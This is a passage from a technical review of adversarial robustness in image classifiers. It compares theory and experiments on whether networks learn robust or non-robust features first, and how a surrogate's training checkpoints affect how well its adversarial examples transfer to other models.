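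The outcome is sensitive to the patch strengths and starting weights. If the single robust patch has strength 3 instead of 2, its sum is 27, which exceeds 15, so the robust feature wins when the starting weights are equal. With the original strength of 2, the robust feature would win if its weight started more than 15/8 (about 1.9) times as large as the non-robust feature's.

Li and Li's theorem covers the case where the non-robust sum is much larger and the patches have very many dimensions. With high probability, standard training then produces a network that fits the training set, does well on new images and can classify from the non-robust features alone. A perturbation that replaces those features with those of another class fools the network almost every time. Constructing this perturbation doesn't require access to the network, so it would also fool any other network trained on the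 same kind of data. This matches Ilyas and colleagues' account of transfer, and it leaves no room for early stopping to improve transfer.

Adversarial training changes the result but not the initial order. In the simulation, the adversarially trained network also learned the non-robust feature first, and its accuracy under attack stayed at zero until about epoch 150. By then it relied on the non-robust feature enough for the attack to erase that feature from the training images, so the weight on it stopped growing. The attack budget of 1.2 could reduce the robust feature's strength from 2 to no lower than 0.8, so the network could keep learning from the robust feature.

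The robust share of the output falls in this model too. With equal starting weights, it begins at 8/23, or 35%, and drops below 1% by the time $B$ has grown tenfold. A falling share is therefore compatible with either order, so to tell the two apart, a measurement would have to show when the share falls.

### Which assumptions cause the disagreement

The two results don't contradict each other mathematically, because they make different assumptions, most importantly about the data. We can see this by keeping Li and Li's patches but making their activation linear. The output is then linear in the weights, so the kernel is fixed, as in a very wide network. Starting from zero, $A$ and $B$ grow in proportion to the total strength of each feature, 2 and 15. A feature's contribution to the output is its weight times its total strength, so the contributions are in the ratio 4 to 225, and the non-robust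 feature supplies 98% of the output throughout training.

With a fixed kernel, robust features therefore come first only if they are at the top of the spectrum for the images used. Tsilivis and Kempe observed this in two image collections, whereas Li and Li assume data for which robust features are not at the top.

The activation matters as well, because a steeper curve favours strength over number. These are the sums that govern early growth for different powers:

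| Power $q$ | One robust patch, strength 2 | One robust patch, strength 3 | Fifteen non-robust patches, strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (straight line) | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 15 |
| 3 | 8 | 27 | 15 |
| 4 | 16 | 81 | 15 |

With the original strength of 2, the model learns the robust feature second at every power up to 3 and first, by a narrow margin, at 4. Practical networks mostly use activations that are linear above zero, which would seem to favour dense features, but they also have many layers, and neither analysis covers the effect of depth.

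Letting the features change also enlarges an early lead. In the kernel model, a component's growth slows as the network fits it. With a cubic activation, growth speeds up as the weight increases, which is how an advantage of 15 to 8 became a fifty-fold difference in weight.

The models also differ in whether features compete. Eigenvectors are orthogonal, so each accounts for a part of the labels that the others cannot. After the network has learned the fast ones, the error that drives learning of the slow ones remains. In the patch data, either feature is enough to classify every image, so once the network has learned one, little error remains to drive learning of the other. Photographs probably lie somewhere between these extremes, since networks trained on either of Ilyas and colleagues' separated datasets did not perform quite as well as networks trained on the original images.

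We can't tell from theory alone which model better describes an ordinary image classifier. Tsilivis and Kempe used real images, but their networks learn no new features. Li and Li used a network that does learn features, but trained it on data built to favour one answer. They also report measurements on real images that agree with their theorem.

### Simple features are not always robust

The older idea that networks learn simple patterns first would imply that they learn robust features first if simple patterns were robust. There is good evidence for the preference for simplicity. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) made it precise by measuring a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a classifier needs to make the best use of it. In one of the paper's datasets, a classifier can separate the two classes with one cut along a single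 coordinate. It can also separate them perfectly along any of 49 other coordinates, but this takes four cuts because the classes alternate in five bands.

The trained networks used only the simple coordinate. When Shah and colleagues scrambled it, performance fell to chance, but when they scrambled the other 49 together, performance did not change. They found the same preference in fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. It persisted even when the simple feature predicted the label less well than the complex ones. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, later rigorously defined and established this bias for networks with one hidden layer.

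In the same experiments, however, the simple feature is fragile. The simple coordinate runs from 0.1 to 1 for one class and from −0.1 to −1 for the other, so a change of just over 0.1 can move the nearest points across the boundary. A network that combined all 50 coordinates would keep its points further from the boundary and be harder to attack. Shah and colleagues therefore present simplicity bias as a cause of adversarial vulnerability, which is nearly the reverse of its role in the robust-first hypothesis. Adversarial training didn't remove the bias on their datasets.

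In other data, the simpler feature may also be the more robust one. Shah and colleagues also stacked handwritten zeros and ones on top of CIFAR-10 cars and trucks, so that either half of the image was enough to identify the class. The networks relied on the digits, which were the simpler feature. Bold strokes on a plain background probably take a larger change to disguise than the details that distinguish a car from a truck.

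*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) shows that a network can learn one feature before another even when the two are equally robust. The inputs are lists of +1s and −1s. The label depends on whether the first two entries differ, a rule known as XOR, which no single straight boundary can capture. The third entry is a shortcut that agrees with the label in most examples. The two features are equally robust because flipping the sign of any entry takes a change of just over 1, and flipping either of the first two is enough to reverse the XOR pattern. The network still learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast.

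The shortcut's effect on later training depends on how often it fails. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if exceptions are rare enough, the shortcut suppresses the XOR pattern, even with enough data to learn that pattern if there were no shortcut. The network then classifies nearly all the typical examples correctly but misclassifies nearly all the exceptions. If exceptions are more common, the weight on the shortcut rises at first, then falls once the network's confidence in the shortcut exceeds the shortcut's actual reliability, which is 90% when 10% of examples are exceptions. In simulations, some neurons then learned the XOR pattern while others kept the shortcut throughout.

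This work concerns misleading correlations in the training data, not adversarial perturbations, so it isn't direct evidence about transfer. It shows that a network that learns features can reduce its reliance on an early one, which cannot happen with a fixed kernel. It also suggests that later features appear only when the earlier ones leave enough errors to correct. That would explain why the network in the wavy-curve experiment went beyond its straight boundary, which still misclassified some points. It would also explain why Shah and colleagues' networks never used their complex coordinates, since the simple coordinate left no errors.

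### The optimizer changes the bias

Most of these results concern plain gradient descent or SGD, in which each weight's step is proportional to its gradient. Adam, another common training method, divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so weights with small gradients move almost as far as those with large ones. A simplified version, sign descent, moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of the gradient to set the direction.

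Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Rich and the Simple* that the choice of optimizer can change what a two-layer network learns. Their data form three clusters, which a bent boundary separates best. Gradient descent learns a straight boundary that uses only one of the two informative coordinates, while sign descent learns a bent one that uses both.

Experiments with Adam were consistent with this. Vasudeva and colleagues trained small networks on digits with a corner patch whose colour indicated the class, then switched the colours at test time. Accuracy was 66.6% with SGD and 86% with Adam. They also trained a ResNet-18 on images of digits stacked on cars and trucks, where the digit matched the label in 95% of training images. On the worst-classified group of test images, accuracy was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data raised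 these scores to 71.0% and 84.7%. Even the SGD network had therefore learned a good deal about the vehicles, although its original output hardly reflected this.

Using sign descent would also change the outcome in Li and Li's model. Each of their features lies along a separate coordinate, so in the noise-free version sign descent would raise $A$ and $B$ by the same amount at every step, regardless of the two sums. With equal weights, the robust feature would keep its 35% share of the output instead of falling to almost nothing.

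In *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, Ma (2023) found that networks trained with SGD were far more robust to perturbations than networks trained with adaptive methods such as Adam, though their accuracy on clean images was similar. Natural images contain frequencies that are irrelevant to classification, and the networks trained with adaptive methods were sensitive to changes in those frequencies.

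Both findings make sense if equalising the steps mainly strengthens patterns that plain gradient descent would leave weak. In the patch data that pattern is the robust one, but in natural images it may often be a faint frequency that an attacker can exploit. A surrogate trained with Adam could therefore learn its features in a different order from one trained with SGD on the same images.

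## Experiments that measure which features are learned first

To study the order of learning, Benz and colleagues tracked a proxy for feature robustness while a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They also trained networks on altered images whose robust and non-robust features correspond to different classes, so a network's predictions show which kind it is using.

### Gradient similarity

Accuracy under attack can be low because a network has learned very little, or because what it has learned is brittle. Benz and colleagues wanted to tell these cases apart, so they used accuracy on unaltered images to measure how useful a network's features are and looked for a separate measure of how robust they are. They chose local input gradient similarity (LIGS):

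$$\mathrm{LIGS} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\nabla_x L(x,y)\cdot\nabla_x L(x+\nu,y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x,y)\|\;\|\nabla_x L(x+\nu,y)\|}\right]$$

Here $\nu$ is a small change to the image, usually random noise. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the loss gradients at the original image and at the changed image. It equals 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A high average means that the loss is almost linear around each image, and earlier research had linked this local linearity to robustness. As a check, Benz and colleagues added a term to the training loss that favors high LIGS. Accuracy under attack rose by a large margin, while clean accuracy hardly changed.

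LIGS fell during standard training but stayed close to 1 during adversarial training. In standard training, it also fell when $\nu$ was an adversarial perturbation instead of random noise. Benz and colleagues concluded that the network relies more and more on non-robust features during standard training.

This conclusion depends on how well LIGS tracks feature robustness, and it fails to do so in the two-measurement example. The classifier there has the same gradient direction, (2, 20), everywhere, so its LIGS is exactly 1, even though a change of 0.1 to each measurement fools it. A classifier that used only the large, robust measurement would also score 1. LIGS measures how much the loss curves near an image. In deep networks, high curvature and brittleness often occur together, but curvature can also increase because the network fits finer detail.

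Results on the separated-feature datasets only partly support LIGS as a measure of how robust a network's features are. By the end of training, LIGS was above 0.9 for a network trained on the robust set and very low for one trained on the random-label set, as it should be. But on the random-label set, LIGS first rose while the network's accuracy was still at chance, then fell sharply once the network began to learn. Benz and colleagues say that in the early phase the network learns features that are robust but hardly useful. By Ilyas and colleagues' definition, however, a robust feature must be useful, and the random-label set should contain almost no useful robust features. Since LIGS falls steeply even there, its fall on ordinary images doesn't by itself show that the network learned robust features first.

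### Images whose features disagree

The second experiment avoids this problem because it counts the network's answers. Benz and colleagues took images from the robust set, with robust features of class $t+1$, and gave them non-robust features of class $t$, so an image might have the robust features of a frog and the non-robust features of a dog. They then tracked the network's accuracy against each class.

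Accuracy on the robust class rose quickly in the first few epochs, peaked at around 80%, and then fell sharply. Accuracy on the non-robust class climbed slowly, overtook it, and levelled off. This is the most direct evidence for the order claim, since a deep network trained in the usual way on images containing both kinds of feature used the robust kind first.

Benz and colleagues also concluded that the network later forgot most of the robust features it had learned. The curves don't establish this, because accuracy counts only the top class for each image. Suppose a network's evidence for "frog" stays at 4 throughout training while its evidence for "dog" grows from 1 to 6. Its answer changes from frog to dog, and its accuracy on the robust class collapses, even though it has forgotten nothing. The falling-share version of the hypothesis therefore predicts the same curves as the forgetting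 version. Retraining only the network's last layer on images that have just the robust cue could distinguish the two. In a similar test, Vasudeva and colleagues recovered a good deal of information about vehicles that their networks' answers had not shown.

It is also unclear how far the order carries over to ordinary photographs, because the strength of each cue in the conflict dataset depends on the procedure that makes the images. In Li and Li's theoretical patch model, raising the strength of the single robust patch from 2 to 3 reversed the order. Cue strength seems to matter in practice too. On the shifted-label set, Ilyas and colleagues' network mostly followed the non-robust cue, while Nakkiran's smaller network, with a different budget, mostly followed the robust one. A conflict dataset with a fainter robust cue might well produce a different order.

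### The role of batch normalization

Benz and colleagues repeated these experiments without batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal activations. This time, the network followed the robust class in the conflict dataset throughout training and ignored the non-robust one.

Without normalization, the network also learned nothing from the random-label set, and its accuracy stayed at 10%, the rate expected from guessing. With normalization, it began to learn only after about 25 epochs. The delay recurred with different random starts. Gubri and colleagues left the random-label and shifted-label sets out of their surrogate training because training on them was unstable.

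The 25-epoch delay probably exaggerates how slowly networks learn non-robust features from ordinary images. In the random-label set, the visible content of each picture is unrelated to its label, so the network has to pick out a faint signal among strong but useless patterns. In an ordinary photograph of a frog, the visible content and the faint signal both indicate the label "frog".

The two-measurement example suggests one reason normalization matters so much. Suppose a linear classifier starts with zero weights and receives the raw measurements, $0.5y$ and $0.05y$. Gradient descent increases the weight on the large measurement ten times as fast. Because each weight multiplies its own measurement, the large measurement contributes 100 times as much to the output. If we first divide each measurement by its standard deviation, both become $y$ and contribute equally from the first step. Normalization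 would then remove the early advantage of strong signals. The channels of a real network mix many patterns, so this is only a sketch of what might happen.

Benz and colleagues leave the cause open, but some of their comparisons fit the sketch. Three other normalization methods, which also rescale activations but compute the averages differently, made networks more vulnerable too. These are the results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, where the attack has an ℓ2 budget of 0.25:

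| Normalization | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 29.2% |
| Batch | 95.6% | 9.2% |
| Instance | 93.4% | 10.8% |
| Layer | 90.4% | 7.2% |
| Group | 92.6% | 6.4% |

Group normalization barely changed clean accuracy but removed most of the network's resistance to attack, so higher accuracy alone doesn't explain the added vulnerability. Easier optimization doesn't seem to fully explain it either. When Benz and colleagues replaced batch normalization with a weight initialization that also makes deep networks trainable, clean accuracy stayed about the same but LIGS was higher.

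The table also shows that the conflict dataset overstates the effect. In that dataset, a network without normalization appeared to use only robust features, but on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, a small attack removed most of such a network's accuracy. On ImageNet, an attack with a budget of 1/255 reduced the accuracy of a VGG-16 without normalization from 71.6% to 1.8%. Networks without normalization evidently have many brittle features, or other weaknesses, when they train on real photographs.

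### Two pathways

Nitin's 2021 paper also reports that networks don't always learn non-robust features. Training can follow one of two pathways, depending on the hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, chosen before training). On one pathway, the network never learns predictive non-robust features, so the order in the paper's title, robust before non-robust, can describe only the other pathway.

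Benz and colleagues also varied several hyperparameters, most of which had little effect on LIGS. Wider networks scored slightly higher and deeper ones slightly lower. Strong weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, raised LIGS early on and lowered it slightly by the end. LIGS doesn't measure non-robust features, so it could miss a change in them, which may explain why these results appear to disagree with Nitin's about how much hyperparameters matter. Networks trained with Adam also scored slightly higher than networks trained with SGD, a doubtful ranking given that Ma found SGD networks far more robust when he perturbed their inputs.

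Both papers give reason to doubt that all networks learn robust and non-robust features in the same order. For transfer attacks, though, networks with batch normalization matter most, because attackers usually use standard surrogates that include it.

### Attack success at successive checkpoints

If a network learns mainly robust features at first, attacks on its early checkpoints should fail more often than attacks on later ones. Wang and Horne found that attack success rose only slightly early in training, as described above, and then levelled off. Their abstract describes a stage at which networks begin to rely heavily on non-robust features, but the slight rise better fits the paper's conclusion that networks use both kinds of features from the start.

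Wang and Horne divided the learning rate by ten after 40,000 and 60,000 training steps, at about epochs 51 and 77 of 100. They saw no lasting rise in attack success late in training, so neither cut seems to have started a new period of non-robust learning.

However, the attack success rate in this experiment could rise clearly only at the smallest budgets. Wang and Horne used budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, and at most of these almost every attack on a standard network succeeds. Crawford and colleagues measured 66.5% accuracy for a standard ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 at 1/255, but only 3.7% at 3/255. If attacks already succeed more than nine times in ten, the network could become much more brittle without the success rate rising much.

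Attack success also depends on a network's weakest features rather than on the mixture. In the two-measurement example, an attack with a budget of 0.1 succeeds once the small measurement outweighs what is left of the large one. Giving the small measurement more weight after that would change the mixture but not the success rate.

Subject to these limits, both sets of results suggest that the main shift from robust to non-robust features happens early in training. In the conflict dataset, the robust class peaked within the first few epochs, and Wang and Horne saw attack success rise only while accuracy was still climbing towards 80%. If the shift happens that early, it is over well before the point a third of the way through training where Gubri and colleagues found the best CIFAR-10 surrogates. LIGS kept falling for longer, but it is the least direct of the three measurements.

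### Measurements that favour non-robust features

Li and Li reached a different conclusion using real images. Alongside their patch-data theorem, they measured feature learning accuracy, their term for how well a network classifies images that contain only one kind of feature.

Li and Li rebuilt each dataset in nearly the same way as Ilyas and colleagues, by matching the representations of a reference network. An adversarially trained reference gave a robust version of the dataset, and a standard one gave a non-robust version. They then trained new networks on the original images and recorded the networks' accuracy on both versions throughout training.

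The experiments used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. On all three datasets, networks in standard training learned mainly the non-robust features. Adversarial training held these back and strengthened the robust features.

The non-robust version may account for part of this result because, like Ilyas and colleagues' non-robust set, it can also contain robust features. Benz and colleagues avoided the corresponding dataset in their main experiments for this reason. A high score on the non-robust version therefore means that the new network resembles another standard network, as we would expect of any network trained in the standard way.

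The choice of robust reference network matters even more. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* reports a very similar measurement on fully trained networks, but uses several reference networks, each adversarially trained with a different ℓ2 budget. The table shows the accuracy of a separate, standard network on the rebuilt test images. ImageNet-9 is a version of ImageNet reduced to nine classes and small images.

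| Budget used to train the reference | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 58.3% | 51.9% |
| 1/16 | 79.9% | 76.3% |
| 1/4 | 75.1% | 63.4% |
| 1/2 | 69.2% | 54.6% |
| 1 | 56.3% | 47.2% |

The top row corresponds to Li and Li's non-robust version, and the other rows to increasingly strict robust versions. For budgets up to 1/2, the standard network did better on the robust images than on the non-robust ones, which is the opposite of what Li and Li found. At a budget of 1, it did slightly worse on the robust images.

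Li and Li trained their CIFAR-10 reference with a budget of 8/255 per colour value, which allows an ℓ2 distance of up to 1.74, well beyond the last row. If accuracy keeps falling as the budget grows, a standard network should score clearly lower on their robust version than on their non-robust one, and the two papers' results would be consistent. Standard networks would then learn mildly robust features very well and highly robust ones much less well. The claim that non-robust features dominate would hold only if a feature had to withstand large perturbations to count as robust.

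This reconciliation is only a likely explanation because it compares different architectures and different measures of perturbation size. It also concerns trained networks, whereas the robust-first hypothesis is about the order in which networks learn features during training. Repeating Li and Li's measurement at every epoch, with a range of references, would show whether networks learn the mildly robust features first, the highly robust ones first, or all of them together.

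Li and Li agree with Benz and colleagues that standard networks end up heavily dependent on non-robust features. They disagree about the early epochs, which they studied with different data and different measurement methods. Benz and colleagues' clearest result comes from artificial images with conflicting cues, while Li and Li trained on ordinary images, where the cues agree, and separated the features only for testing. The difference in methods could explain the disagreement, but nobody has checked by applying both methods to the same training run.

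### How well the datasets separate the features

Most of these experiments, and the direct tests of transfer, depend on separating robust and non-robust features into different sets of images. Later work suggests that this separation is only partial.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* argues that many non-robust features are small parts of robust ones. A dog's overall shape is a robust feature, for example, while the texture of its nose is predictive but easy to disturb. Other non-robust features might be accidental patterns in the dataset, unrelated to what people see as a dog. If all non-robust features were accidental, a network that had learned only non-robust features should perform no better than chance on images that contain only robust ones.

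A network trained on a random-label set did better than that, scoring 21% to 23% on the robust versions of the CIFAR-10 test images, where guessing gives 10%. Some of this accuracy could come from the traces of robust features that Goh had found in such sets, so the experiment included a second network, trained with systematically swapped labels as in the shifted-label set. This network scored 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10, only slightly above guessing. On ImageNet-9, where guessing gives 11%, it scored 22% to 24%, a margin that is hard to dismiss.

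If the texture of a dog's nose is part of the dog's shape, it is less meaningful to ask which one a network learns first. The network might learn the texture early, as a step towards learning the shape, and both would then count towards its progress on robust images.

Crawford and colleagues found a problem on the robust side. They gave a ResNet-50 standard training on the robust set and compared it with networks trained in other ways, using per-pixel attacks:

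| Training | Unaltered images | Attacked, 3/255 | Attacked, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, standard | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Original images, adversarial | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |
| Robust set, standard | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Non-robust set, standard | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |

At an attack budget of 8/255, the network trained on the robust set was almost as easy to fool as an ordinary one. Most of the successful attacks also changed the outputs of other networks trained in the same way, which suggests that its weaknesses came from shared features rather than from quirks of that network unrelated to any pattern in the data.

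Crawford and colleagues then used this network as the reference for a new "robust" set. If the network had learned only robust features, the new images should have looked like the classes in their labels, as images in the original robust set do. Instead, they mostly looked like the random pictures the procedure started from, as images in the non-robust set do. The network had learned non-robust features from images meant to contain only robust ones. Crawford and colleagues explain this by saying that a dataset doesn't determine which features a network will use, because there are many ways to process the same images and get the labels right.

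This is another reason to be wary of LIGS. Benz and colleagues measured LIGS values above 0.9 for a ResNet-18 trained on the robust set, which their framework treats as a sign of very robust features. But Crawford and colleagues' larger network, trained on the same kind of data, had almost no robustness to perturbations of size 8/255.

Two other results show that the robust set's features are robust only to small changes in pixel values, and only up to a point. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* tested networks trained on robust sets with AutoAttack, a group of attacks that is harder to withstand than the usual iterated one. At 4/255, accuracy was only about 12% even in one of the better cases. Wang and Horne found that networks trained on the robust set were less robust to small rotations and shifts of the image than networks trained on the original images.

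The datasets are still usable for comparisons. At 3/255, Crawford and colleagues' networks kept 42.2% accuracy after training on the robust set and 3.4% after training on the non-robust set, so the two sets teach features of very different brittleness. It is safer to treat the sets as "more robust" and "less robust" than as pure samples of each kind. A large difference between them in an experiment is then good evidence, but the lack of a difference could arise because each set contains both kinds of feature.

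*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* questions whether the non-robust set contains real features of the images at all. It compares ordinary supervised training with three kinds of self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from images without labels. In the first, the network learns to match two distorted copies of the same picture, in the second to fill in missing patches, and in the third to remove noise. After each kind of training, the paper fits a linear classifier to the network's representation and divides its accuracy by the accuracy obtained in the same way from the original images. In the worst of the four cases on CIFAR-10, the robust set reached 79% of the original accuracy and the non-robust set only 31%. The paper concludes that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to supervised learning.

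The comparison is somewhat biased against the non-robust set. Its images still mostly show the random pictures they started from, which are unrelated to their labels, and a network trained without labels will learn to represent those pictures. In the robust set, the visible content matches the label. Poor results on the non-robust set would therefore be likely even if its faint patterns did predict the labels.

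Whether these patterns count as real may not matter much for transfer between ordinary classifiers, since the surrogate and target both learn from labels and can pick up the same shortcuts. The same paper found that adversarial examples transferred well between supervised networks with different architectures but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when the architecture was the same. Whether and when a network learns a non-robust feature therefore depends on what it is trained to do, and the evidence on learning order comes almost entirely from supervised image classifiers.

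## How transfer rises and falls along a training run

Researchers measure how transfer changes during training by saving a surrogate's checkpoints, making adversarial examples with each one, and testing them on the same targets. Transfer rises steeply at first and later falls, even while the surrogate's accuracy on ordinary images is still improving.

### The shape of the curve

Benz and colleagues followed a ResNet-18 as it trained on CIFAR-10 and tested its adversarial examples on five target models. Success rates rose sharply in the early epochs and then declined gradually. They found a similar curve for a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet.

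Gubri and colleagues crafted adversarial examples on a ResNet-50 at every epoch of its training and tested them on ten target models for each dataset. On CIFAR-10, the checkpoint whose examples transferred best fell between epochs 51 and 55 of 150 for every target. On ImageNet, it was at epoch 31 or 35 of 90 for some targets and at 62 or 67 for others. All of these epochs came shortly after a cut in the learning rate. On CIFAR-10, transfer peaked again after the second cut, at epoch 100. Accuracy on ordinary images kept rising at the end of training while transfer fell.

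Researchers knew of the effect before they linked it to robust features. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Miller and Vosoughi (2020) tested five architectures as both surrogates and targets. When they varied the initial learning rate of a ResNet-18 surrogate over 90 epochs of training, the checkpoint that transferred best always came between epochs 30 and 35 or 60 and 65.

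They also varied the target's stage of training, testing surrogates from every third epoch of one ResNet-18 against targets from every third epoch of another. Examples made on surrogates from epochs 20 to 40 transferred well to targets from almost every epoch, so an early surrogate's advantage doesn't come from matching the target's stage of training.

*Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) reports a much earlier peak. In its CIFAR-10 experiment, the attack success rate of a ResNet-18 surrogate trained on synthetic images rose rapidly until about epoch 5, then gradually fell as test accuracy climbed. The synthetic images may have contributed to the early fall, since the surrogate could learn details that real photographs lack.

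A peak in transfer near epoch 5 fits the early shift towards non-robust features in the conflict dataset, but a peak just after epoch 50 comes too late to match that shift.

### How much early stopping helps

With a budget of 4/255, Gubri and colleagues raised the average success rate on CIFAR-10 from 56.1% to 70.2% by using the checkpoint from epoch 54 instead of the final one. On ImageNet, the checkpoint from epoch 66 raised it only from 17.8% to 20.0%. They chose both checkpoints by testing on a separate group of networks, so an attacker could get the same gains without access to the targets.

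Miller and Vosoughi found larger gains on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 target when the surrogate was another ResNet-18, so lower numbers mean better transfer. The intermediate-level attack starts from an existing adversarial example and strengthens its effect on one of the surrogate's inner layers.

| Attack | Final surrogate | Best early surrogate |
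|---|---|---|
| Plain iterated | 22.4% | 2.2% |
| Iterated with momentum | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| Intermediate-level, from the plain attack | 10.0% | 2.4% |

Miller and Vosoughi picked the best early checkpoint after seeing the results, which makes its transfer look slightly better than it is. The bias is probably small, because the same checkpoint was best against every target for all but one of their attacks.

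A better attack can make up much of the difference (first column). With the final surrogate, switching from the plain attack to the intermediate-level one lowers the target's accuracy by 12.4 points, about 60% of the drop that early stopping achieves with the plain attack. The final network must therefore still contain much of what makes adversarial examples transfer, even though the plain attack uses it poorly. This fits the falling-share version of the robust-first hypothesis better than the version in which networks forget their robust features.

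On ImageNet, the gains from stopping early depended heavily on the surrogate. With the momentum attack, examples made on an early DenseNet-121 cut a ResNet-18 target's accuracy to 5.3%, compared with 17.1% for examples made on the final DenseNet-121. With the roles reversed, examples from an early ResNet-18 cut accuracy to 12.6%, compared with 15.1% for the final one. Stopping early gave no clear benefit with MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones.

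The decline also depends on the target. Two of Gubri and colleagues' ten ImageNet targets were vision transformers, and against these the success rate levelled off at a low value instead of declining. Whatever makes a ResNet-50 from late in training a worse surrogate against convolutional networks seems to matter little against transformers, at least at this budget.

Miller and Vosoughi also found no benefit from early stopping when the surrogate and target were both adversarially trained ResNet-18s that resisted iterated attacks. The robust-first hypothesis predicts this, because adversarial training keeps a network from relying on non-robust features later in training. But these networks trained for only 45 epochs, with a cyclic learning rate instead of one that dropped in steps. Since the learning-rate schedule also affects transfer, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial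 training.

### Overfitting as an explanation

Miller and Vosoughi attribute the decline to the shape of the surrogate's loss. If the loss has many small peaks around each image, an attack may stop on one that exists only in the surrogate, so the resulting example won't fool the target.

They tested this explanation by measuring the similarity between the surrogate's and the target's loss gradients on unaltered images, and the curvature of the surrogate's loss around each image. Gradient similarity jumped after epoch 30, when transfer improved, but in many cases it hardly declined afterwards, so it explains the rise in transfer better than the fall. Curvature reached a local minimum at the best checkpoint for every architecture except MobileNetV2, which gained least from early stopping.

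Momentum helps an attack move past small peaks, so it should help most where curvature is high. Across checkpoints, the correlation between curvature and the benefit of momentum averaged 0.86. In the table's ResNet-18 results, adding momentum lowers the target's accuracy by 6.8 points with the final surrogate and not at all with the early one, which fits this pattern.

These measurements don't rule out the robust-first hypothesis. A rise in curvature, like a fall in LIGS, could come from brittle features or from small peaks unrelated to any useful feature.

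With late surrogates, the attack overfits by exploiting details of one network. Wang and colleagues use the word similarly when they say that better surrogate training reduces overfitting to a single architecture. The surrogates themselves weren't overfitted in the usual sense. Miller and Vosoughi's "fully trained" network is the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out validation images, so its performance on new images hadn't started to get worse.

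In 2025, Li, He and colleagues, in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model’s Training*, used a more conventional measure of overfitting. For each checkpoint $t$, they subtracted validation accuracy from training accuracy to get a gap, $g_t$, and gave the checkpoint the weight

$$p_t = \frac{e^{-k g_t}}{\sum_s e^{-k g_s}}$$

with $k = 1$. If the gap is in percentage points, a checkpoint with a gap of 2 gets about 20 times the weight of one with a gap of 5. Li and colleagues discarded checkpoints with less than 60% of the final validation accuracy, then took the rest in order of weight until they had 98% of the total. The attack averages the gradients of all the chosen checkpoints at each step.

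On ImageNet, about 40 of a ResNet-18's checkpoints had nearly all the weight. Adding highly weighted checkpoints to the attack improved transfer, but adding the most overfitted ones at the end of the list reduced it.

Li and colleagues conclude that a network first learns "task-intrinsic" knowledge, which is needed for the task and which other networks also learn. Later it picks up more "task-irrelevant" knowledge, which is specific to its training images or architecture. This distinction differs from the one between robust and non-robust features, although learning robust features first sounds similar.

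In the two-measurement example, the small measurement predicts the label on every image, including new ones. Learning it would raise training and validation accuracy together without widening the gap between them, so the measurement would count as task-intrinsic, although it is non-robust. A network that memorises the label of an unusual photograph raises only its training accuracy, which widens the gap. But the memorised detail isn't a useful feature, robust or non-robust, by Ilyas and colleagues' definitions.

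The two explanations therefore differ on the effect of features that are brittle but hold for new images. If overfitting causes the decline in transfer, learning such features late should do little harm, because the target networks learn them too, whereas under the robust-first hypothesis, learning them causes the decline. Li and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, because a network's generalization gap may grow during the same epochs as its reliance on non-robust features.

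The continuing rise in clean accuracy doesn't rule out a growing gap between training and validation accuracy. If training accuracy goes from 86% to 100% while validation accuracy goes from 85% to 95%, the network has improved on new images, but the gap has grown from 1 point to 5.

### Early checkpoints or many checkpoints

Li and colleagues' success rates are much higher than those of a single early checkpoint, partly because their attack uses many checkpoints at once. An example that fools 40 versions of a network is less likely to depend on a quirk of one of them. These are average success rates on ImageNet with a budget of 16/255, against four convolutional and four transformer targets:

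| Surrogates | Convolutional targets | Transformer targets |
|---|---|---|
| Four different networks, fully trained | 52.4% | 37.6% |
| 40 late variants of one ResNet-18 | 85.2% | 29.1% |
| ResNet-18 checkpoints, chosen uniformly at random | 80.8% | 27.8% |
| ResNet-18 checkpoints, chosen by small gap | 89.1% | 33.3% |
| ResNet-18 and ViT-Tiny checkpoints, chosen by small gap | 91.1% | 61.8% |

Checkpoints selected from a single ResNet-18 training run beat the four-network ensemble by 36.7 points on convolutional targets. This gap isn't a clean measure of the effect of using early checkpoints, because the ensemble had far fewer models and two of its four were transformers. The second row is a better comparison. It uses variants from LGV, a method that continues training a finished network at a high learning rate and saves the weights along the way. These variants came within 4 points of the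 selected checkpoints, so most of the advantage may come from using many versions of a convolutional network.

The choice of checkpoints still matters. Choosing those with small gaps rather than uniformly at random added 8.3 points on convolutional targets and 5.5 on transformers. Some of this improvement may come from the 60% rule, which excludes barely trained checkpoints.

Li and colleagues also compared ensembles of equal size on CIFAR-10. Forty checkpoints from one ResNet-18 run reached a 99.9% success rate, and 40 fully trained networks, ten from each of four architectures, reached 98.2%. Four fully trained networks had reached 91.7%, so most of the checkpoints' original 8.2-point advantage came from the number of models. The remaining 1.7 points are hard to interpret with success rates this close to 100%.

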